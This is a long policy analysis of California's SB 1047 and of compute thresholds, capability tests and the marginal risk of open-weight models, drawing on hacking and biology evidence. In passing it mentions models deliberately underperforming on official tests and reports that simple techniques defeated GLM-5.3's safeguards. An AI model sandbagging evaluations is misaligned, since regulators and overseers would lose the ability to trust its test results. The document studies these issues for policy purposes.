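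*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more compute at inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. A model of GPT-4's level, however, might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would be hard, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how someone used it. The developer of a closed model can restrict how long customers run it, but anyone who can pay for the chips can run an open-weight model for as long as they like.

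#### Specialized models

The executive order's 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological data shows how hard it is to set a threshold for a specialized field. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that amount, which is less than a hundredth of the general threshold of 10^26. Neither it nor other models near the lower threshold seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so that threshold may have been too low. A developer could also easily avoid it by keeping biological data to just under half of the total, and would then face only the general threshold.

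In 2024, Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for biology. Tools for narrow tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein, need about a hundredth as much compute as general models and depend more on good data. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many university laboratories. Newsom later cited small, specialized models as a reason for his veto.

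### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Newer models provide a test of these arguments. Epoch AI rates general capability with an index built much like Ho's scale. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations of training. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's training compute.

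That ratio probably overstates the progress. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was inefficient for its size. The margins of error on the two scores also overlap almost completely. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about a tenth of the compute.

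OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the model fell below SB 1047's compute threshold, and the bill would not have covered OpenAI's most important model of 2025.

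The table sorts real models by compute and danger. No public measure of danger covers them all, so the table uses a score of 147 on Epoch's index as an illustrative threshold for danger.

| | Dangerous on this assumption | Not dangerous on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^26 operations** | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26; score 147) | No clear example |
| **Below 10^26 operations** | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25; score 150) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24; score 148) | GPT-4 of March 2023 (2.1 × 10^25; score 126) |

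If the cutoff were 148, Grok 4 would move to the empty cell, and the compute threshold would misclassify three of the four models. The index measures general skills such as mathematics and coding, so a high score does not show that a model could help cause a critical harm. Only GPT-4's placement has some other support, because the California Assembly committee considered that model unlikely to be capable of such harm.

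Hooker was therefore right that models well below the threshold would soon match models above it. Heim and Koessler had expected the relationship between compute and capability to change gradually, and thought it unlikely that work after pre-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. Companies then began training models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

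Their case for using compute as a first filter has held up better. Epoch AI still considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can fully make up the difference. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, in work listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A regulator that examines the largest new models will often see a dangerous ability before it appears in a model that anyone can download.

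But four months is a short warning, and the open-weight model that follows may fall below the threshold. A liability law limited to models above 10^26 operations could then apply to the company that first developed the ability and kept its model closed, but not to the company that later released the ability in an open-weight model, which can't be withdrawn. The problem also gets worse as capable models get smaller. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that new frontier capabilities will reach unrestricted models that run on a personal computer in less than a year.

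### Testing capability directly

A bill could instead cover any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software of a power grid, however the model acquired that ability. The test would capture gains from efficient training, distillation and specialized data, as well as gains from extra computation when the model is used, if the testers allowed for it. Large but harmless models would be exempt.

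Such a test could not replace a compute threshold for duties that begin before training, because there would be no model to test. A test also cannot easily prove that an ability is absent. A model may fail because the testers phrased the question badly or gave it too little time, and a user may later find a better method. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that small changes in wording can greatly affect the results, and that researchers disagreed about what makes a test adequate.

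Chance also affects which models a statute covers when it uses a test score as its threshold. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 50% on a test of 100 questions. A model that would answer 52% correctly in the long run still has a 31% chance of scoring below 50% on a particular set of questions. If its developer can take the test three times with new questions and report only the lowest score, the chance of avoiding coverage rises to about 67%.

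Developers would have a reason to choose lenient tests or train a model to do badly on the official one. Heim and Koessler also note that a model might underperform deliberately. A regulator would need access to the model and considerable expertise to detect either. Under a bill like SB 3444, developers would want high scores instead, because coverage could bring immunity.

These problems are much less serious when a test result is evidence rather than a trigger. Under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, a court could have considered which tests a developer chose, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and how it responded to the results. A lucky score of 49% would not have protected a developer that had good reason to distrust it.

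The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission classify a model below that threshold the same way after considering its capabilities, training data and number of users. By Epoch's estimate, Kimi K2.5 falls below even the European threshold, so the Commission would have to use this power to classify it as a systemic risk. An American legislature could give a regulator similar authority, but the regulator would have to classify an open-weight model before its release to prevent dangerous copies from spreading.

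## Whether the lines track marginal risk

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the model's marginal risk also depends on what people could do without it. The first model that can write working software exploits adds a lot of risk if criminals have nothing like it, while the tenth may add almost none, even if both get the same score.

### A six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst considers one kind of misuse at a time:

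1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Show how much risk open-weight models add, given that starting point.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with new defenses.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

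Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. Hackers had long had tools that automatically search software for flaws, and defenders could run the same tools first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to find flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. People had also used Photoshop for years to make fake sexual images of real people, but a fine-tuned open-weight model let someone with no skill make such images of a particular person on an ordinary laptop. The marginal risk in this case was considerable, and good defenses seemed hard to find.

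They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Researchers had shown, for example, that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. The studies could not show on their own that open release had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

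A lack of evidence also does not show that a release is safe. The low rating for hacking depends on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not sharply favor attackers. The framework also cannot settle whether a release should go ahead, because it leaves out the benefits and covers only threats that people have already identified.

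### Compared with what?

The fourth step requires a baseline. A policy brief summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies. By 2026, the capable open models already in circulation were another possible baseline.

The choice changes the conclusion about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards because it thought the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

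GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what an attacker can do with web search and ordinary hacking tools. Epoch AI used it to write working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A search engine can find the same fixes, but a person would still have to write the attack.

Compared with existing open models, it adds less. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The scores come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough. The difference may also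 matter more than 22 points suggests, because Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result.

How much risk GLM-5.3 adds compared with closed models depends on their safeguards. If criminals could get past those as easily as they can get past GLM-5.3's, it would add little. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build complete attacks about five months before GLM-5.3, but the company gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. On these figures, GLM-5.3 gave criminals an ability that they could not easily get from a closed model. The researchers work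 for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an outside test of the same safeguards would be stronger evidence.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model at all should compare the release with everything people can already use, including rival open models and closed models with their actual safeguards. A developer choosing between open and closed release should compare the open release with a closed release of the same model. Once capable models are in circulation, web search alone is the wrong baseline for either decision, although it is useful for measuring how much AI as a whole has added. SB 1047 included a version of this comparison in its exclusion for public information.

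### The moving baseline

If analysts compare each release with the one before, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and each new open-weight model multiplies that chance by 1.3. The last two columns use the formula given earlier for the chance that a successful attack would have failed without the model.

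| Open releases so far | Attacker's chance of success | Points added by the latest release | Chance that the latest release made the difference | Chance that all the releases together did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.4 | 23% | 41% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.7 | 23% | 65% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 1.9 | 23% | 88% |

A court that asked whether an attack more likely than not depended on the latest model would never hold a developer responsible, even though the eight releases together have raised the risk eightfold. The eighth release adds about six times as many percentage points of risk as the first. Those points represent extra attacks on society, so a test based only on ratios misses the growing damage.

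The best open-weight score on ExploitBench also rose in the summer of 2026, from 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June to 32% for Kimi K3 in July and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Together the two increases more than doubled the score, though neither did so alone. These scores don't measure an attacker's chance of success, so they show only how quickly the baseline can move.

A legislature could fix the baseline instead, for example by comparing every release with the tools available in 2023. The eighth developer would then be responsible for risk that seven others had created, and stopping its release would lower the attacker's chance only from 8.2% to 6.3%. A better rule for release decisions would limit the percentage points that each release adds to the current risk. It would permit the small early increases and begin to block releases as the increases grew. But nobody can yet estimate those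 increases precisely enough to write a limit into a statute.

### Evidence from biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

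Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups called YouTube their most useful resource.

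So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. By the formula above, that estimate means AI made the difference in about 30% of successes, too few to meet the civil standard of more likely than not. At the top of the range, the figure is 62%, which would meet the standard.

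The baseline in this trial was web search, which usually makes marginal risk look large, so the modest result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It is less reassuring about those of late 2026, because the participants' models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and better models or specialized tools may correct that weakness. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

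Anthropic has since become more cautious about its own models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold, for help with novel ones. These decisions are about which precautions to take and do not measure how much a model would improve a terrorist's chances, but they do suggest that nobody should rely on the 2025 trial to defend a release in 2026.

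None of this evidence gives a reason to treat a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations differently from one trained with 9 × 10^25. Participants in the trial could switch freely between models, and GPT-5, which they received in August, falls below 10^26 by the estimate given earlier. The trial would probably miss a doubling of the odds, so it could not separate two models whose compute differs by a fifth. The results would have supported a light burden on both releases in mid-2025, and would support careful biological testing of both by late 2026.

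### Evidence from hacking

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a model's hacking ability can lead to harm more directly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests concern exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

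The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded far more serious flaws in their software than in a typical month of 2025, but Anthropic was funding the search with up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In the framework's terms, the model's marginal contribution was mainly in exploits.

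Epoch AI also found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. Similarly, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Z.ai built both on the same base model and attributes every gain to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Both versions of each model would fall on the same side of almost any compute threshold unless the later training was enormous. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations could therefore be much better at hacking than one trained with just over that number, if its developer put more effort into the relevant later training.

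### How far open models lag

An open-weight model can usually do little that the best closed models can't, but it lets people use the same abilities without the closed developers' safeguards. How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

The newest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days at release.

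Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British testing body AISI, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most models released in 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, its American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier at hacking (CAISI, 2026). After GLM-5.3 came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index. The lag may have grown because Mythos Preview was such a large advance for closed models. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open models trail the best private ones by more than any of these figures.

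SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Ergo's label, 1.1T-A55B, conventionally means that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. By the formula for training compute, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, some 20 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If Amazon used 50 trillion, the total was about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the threshold. The ARCH Act could still cover Ergo if Amazon had carried out a larger training run for some other model and Ergo met the Act's capability test.

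### Developers outside a state's reach

The strongest open-weight models of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the GLM series, come from Chinese companies. A state law may not deter those companies much, even if their models cross its thresholds.

Suppose a criminal downloads a Chinese model and uses it to disable a water system in California. A California court can hold the developer liable only if it has jurisdiction, which generally requires that the developer directed some activity at the state and that the claim relates to that activity. The Attorney General has a reasonable argument for jurisdiction if the developer sells access to its models to Californian businesses, but a weaker one if it only posted the weights on a website open to anyone in the world.

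A state that wins its case may still collect nothing. A developer with American customers, bank accounts or subsidiaries has something to lose. If all its assets are in China, the state would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and courts everywhere are reluctant to collect a foreign government's penalties. The bills also put liability on developers, not on the American websites and cloud companies that distribute and run the models.

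The federal government has stronger tools, such as sanctions and export controls. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese models' safeguards are consistently weak, and that Washington should act directly against their developers as well as test their models. But federal policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

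### Would deterring American releases help?

If state law mainly deters American developers, and Chinese companies publish equally capable weights anyway, the law removes little risk. For example, when Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score and had been out for almost a month. Unless Ergo was better at something dangerous, withholding its weights would have prevented very little harm. Uren (2026) makes a related point about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep AI hacking abilities from malicious users.

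Deterrence also has drawbacks. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many of their users would presumably switch to Chinese models, which could add to the risk if those models have weaker safeguards. Defenders would also lose useful tools. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

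Supporters of liability can answer that Ergo is the wrong example, because the release that matters is the next one to surpass every open model. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5.2 would have given everyone an ability that no open model yet had, and the developer could not have undone the release if it proved to be a mistake.

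A delay can be valuable even if a Chinese model eventually catches up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new hacking ability would cause $2 billion of damage a month if everyone had it, and that defenders need six months from its first appearance to repair the flaws it exposes. If an American developer publishes the weights immediately, the damage comes to $12 billion. If it keeps the model closed and a Chinese open-weight model catches up after four months, the damage lasts only two months and comes to $4 billion, which is $8 billion less.

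Defenders have used such a delay. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview while access was restricted. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for the same reason. The benefit is smaller for biological weapons, because society cannot fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months. A four-month delay might then avoid only four months of risk, unless governments used the time to stockpile treatments or improve the screening of DNA orders.

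The case against deterring American releases is therefore strong for models that trail the best open model but weak for models that would overtake it. A compute threshold separates these two groups only by coincidence. It would have rightly exempted Ergo, but an American company could also advance the open frontier through later training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, without coming near 10^26 operations.

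A bill could instead base liability on whether a release would be clearly more dangerous than every open-weight model already available. That would spare American companies from liability for publishing what Chinese companies have already published. But it would bring back the moving baseline, because American and Chinese developers could take turns releasing models that were each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

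## How developers and open-source advocates contested SB 1047

SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. By August, it had attracted more hostility from large technology companies, startup founders and investors than any other AI bill in the state that year, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Opponents argued mostly in letters, and their demands differed.

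Meta told legislators that SB 1047 would deter innovation. Google predicted that California would become one of the least favorable places in the world to develop AI. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders, warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The well-known researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was not one of them.

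Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, also supported it. In a joint letter with two other professors, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) called his bill "light touch" and listed three stricter ideas he had rejected: automatic liability for harm, a state license for each release, and lawsuits by members of the public.

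### Regulating models or their uses

Many opponents thought the law should punish people who misuse AI, not its developers. LeCun argued on social media that developers would stop developing their technology if the law made them liable for its misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or host open models, compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

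Anthropic (2024) answered this objection in a July 23 letter. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent this. But Anthropic argued that an AI system is intelligent and its developer can train it to refuse, so the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

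This is a good answer for closed models. For open-weight models, whose refusals users can easily remove, it still supports a duty to take care, but developers under that duty are much more likely to decide not to release the model.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also objected that the bill addressed hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, for which she said there was ample evidence (Lofgren, 2024). Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. Studies of existing models could not settle the dispute because the bill covered only models larger than any then released.

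Some opponents rejected rules for developers altogether, so no amendment could have satisfied them. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter written after the August changes, acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith but still called for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a covered model, but they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. In an August essay for Fortune, Li argued that the requirement would hold back open-source development and the academic research that depends on it. Lofgren warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time".

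Wiener had written in May that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The summer's drafts were less clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarized the June definition of a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the control condition applied only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out to Wiener on August 2, saying that the duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.

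Supporters could reply that the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies on other people's computers were exempt. The committee read the bill this way and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". But a company deciding whether to publish its weights would have wanted clearer wording, which the California Legislature added in the enrolled text by limiting the duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives under the same control. After that change, the claim that open-weight developers could not comply was wrong.

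Lofgren's entrepreneur would have faced a greater risk with a closed model, because its owner can withdraw it at any time, even if no law requires a shutdown switch. Andreessen Horowitz also worried that hackers would exploit such switches, as they exploit backdoors in encrypted systems. However, the developer of a closed model can shut it down by turning off its own servers, without any hidden code in the model.

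One shutdown requirement could still have affected users of open weights. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to be able to cut off a customer's access and shut down any models the customer was running there. This applied only to customers that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and few startups rent that much.

### Would the thresholds reach small developers?

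Wiener said that the bill would not affect the vast majority of startups, because training a covered model cost more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz called this figure "largely meaningless", since several startups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill's threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to the money a company had raised. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $40 million on computing for its largest model would have had no duties under the bill.

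The firm also reported that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. It used a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained the three models from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill covered none of them.

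Andreessen Horowitz's comparison with the export controls of the 1990s was better. Those rules restricted sales of "supercomputers" with less computing power than a modern phone, which shows how outdated a fixed compute threshold can become. The bill's $100 million cost condition largely solved this problem for models trained from scratch. The bill had no cost condition for fine-tuning when Andreessen Horowitz wrote, but the August amendments added one of $10 million.

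The opponents disagreed about who should have the power to change the thresholds. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected startups and universities to exceed the compute threshold soon, and wanted the law to require regular updates. Andreessen Horowitz feared that an agency with the power to change the thresholds would use it to regulate more startups. The enrolled bill required yearly updates to the compute thresholds but left the dollar figures to the Legislature.

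Small companies could still suffer indirectly, because many of them use models that large companies give away. On August 19, two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), raised the separate concern that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators and protect their own position. They suggested finding ways for small companies to comply safely with the same rules, nearly the opposite of what Andreessen Horowitz wanted.

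### Legal uncertainty and open releases

In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill set "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that did not yet exist. He added that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Ng made a similar complaint at a Y Combinator event, where he said he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

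Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that if the law required Meta to vouch for copies of its models after other people had removed the safeguards, the company's lawyers might advise against publishing any model above the thresholds.

The article also raised the question of whether Meta could have argued in court that the benefits of a release justified its risk, and the amendments never answered it. A truck can carry a bomb, but nobody would ban trucks for that reason, and a model that helps hackers can also help defenders repair their software. Meta probably could have made this argument, since courts often weigh the usefulness of an activity when they decide whether a risk was reasonable. But none of the bill's four factors for judging care mentioned benefits, so a cautious lawyer might not have relied on it.

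Wiener replied that the law was vaguer without the bill, because people could sue any developer for failing to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited, since a contract between a developer and a user often rules out negligence claims for purely financial losses. This point is reasonable for customers, but it matters less for the catastrophes in SB 1047, whose victims would mostly have no contract with the developer and would often suffer injury or property damage.

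Some warnings were exaggerated. The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", but the bill's criminal penalties were for perjury, which does not cover honest mistakes. Still, company officers would have had to describe very uncertain risks under oath. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

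Lofgren also overstated the bill when she wrote that it required companies to "adhere to" guidance that nobody had yet written. The bill only required them to consider that guidance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In a July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety protocol without dictating its contents, and to hold them liable if a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It objected to large penalties before any harm had occurred, because safety methods were still experimental and regulators might require the wrong ones.

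Anthropic got much of what it asked for. Besides the changes to reasonable care and civil penalties, the August amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and the rules on uniform pricing.

Legislators rejected other requests. Developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, not the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and cloud companies still had to collect information about large customers. Anthropic had asked that the state be allowed only to raise the compute threshold, but the enrolled bill let the state raise or lower it. The definition of critical harm still included an open-ended category of comparably severe harms.

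In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. It still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred and about binding state rules for auditors. It also thought the bill's supporters had caused some of the opposition by recognizing the burden of unnecessary rules so late.

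The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote a letter opposing the bill. It argued that frontier models raise national security questions that the federal government should handle, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. The letter did not object to the thresholds or propose any amendments. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state.

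SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that preempted it, so OpenAI's argument was strongest if Congress was close to passing such a law.

| Objection | Change to the bill | Complaint that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The law should regulate misuse, not models | None | The bill still put duties on developers |
| Nobody can shut down published weights | Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | Developers could still withdraw closed models that other businesses rely on |
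| The thresholds will reach small developers | Cost conditions of $100 million and, for fine-tuning, $10 million | Startups could lose access to large open models |
| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | "Reasonable care", with four factors | Safety testing had few settled standards |
| Officers could face perjury charges | Perjury provision removed | Fines and damages could still be large |
| A new agency would have too much power | Frontier Model Division abolished | Another agency would set binding rules for auditors |

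### Forecasts of harm and evidence for it

Many opponents predicted that the bill would greatly reduce open releases. Lofgren wrote that developers would naturally respond by no longer publishing models. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier, and warned that this would also harm safety research. On August 30, after the last amendments, Mozilla (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source.

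The letters contain little evidence for these forecasts. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited the most concrete example, Meta's decision in July 2024 not to offer an advanced model in the European Union. That decision shows legal uncertainty can affect a release, but Meta's dispute in Europe was largely about privacy law and the use of personal data for training, not liability for catastrophes. Withholding a model from one market is also a much smaller step than not publishing it at all.

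Meta's statements deserve some weight because the company knew its own plans best, but it also had an interest in fewer rules. Meta trained its largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's compute threshold. The bill would therefore not have applied to the most powerful open-weight model available when the Legislature was debating it.

Open models became much better over the next two years without necessarily coming closer to the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a sixth as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B. The prediction that SB 1047 would end open models near the frontier therefore looks exaggerated. But the bill never took effect, so nobody can know whether it would have led an American company to cancel a larger release. Understanding AI described a plausible intermediate outcome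 in which companies kept powerful models closed and openly released only weaker ones below the thresholds.

The Berkeley professor Ion Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and by 2026 Chinese companies had the strongest open-weight models anyway, though the bill might have brought this about sooner.

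Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener said the technology industry had made the same threat over the state's 2018 privacy law and had then stayed. That is a reason to doubt the prediction, but the privacy law applied to companies wherever they were, so they had little reason to move. The same would have been true of SB 1047 if it applied to anyone doing business in California, but Andreessen Horowitz argued that its text contained no such rule.

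### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, but he objected to how it decided which models to cover.

Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous. Later evidence supports his point about smaller models, since models trained with far less than 10^26 operations have matched larger ones. But the argument does not by itself justify a veto. A law that covers some dangerous models gives more protection than no law, unless it makes people less careful about the others. Newsom gave no evidence that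 it would, and the bill left existing liability for smaller models in place.

The bill's whistleblower rules also applied to models below the thresholds. They protected employees of covered developers who reported that any of the company's models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

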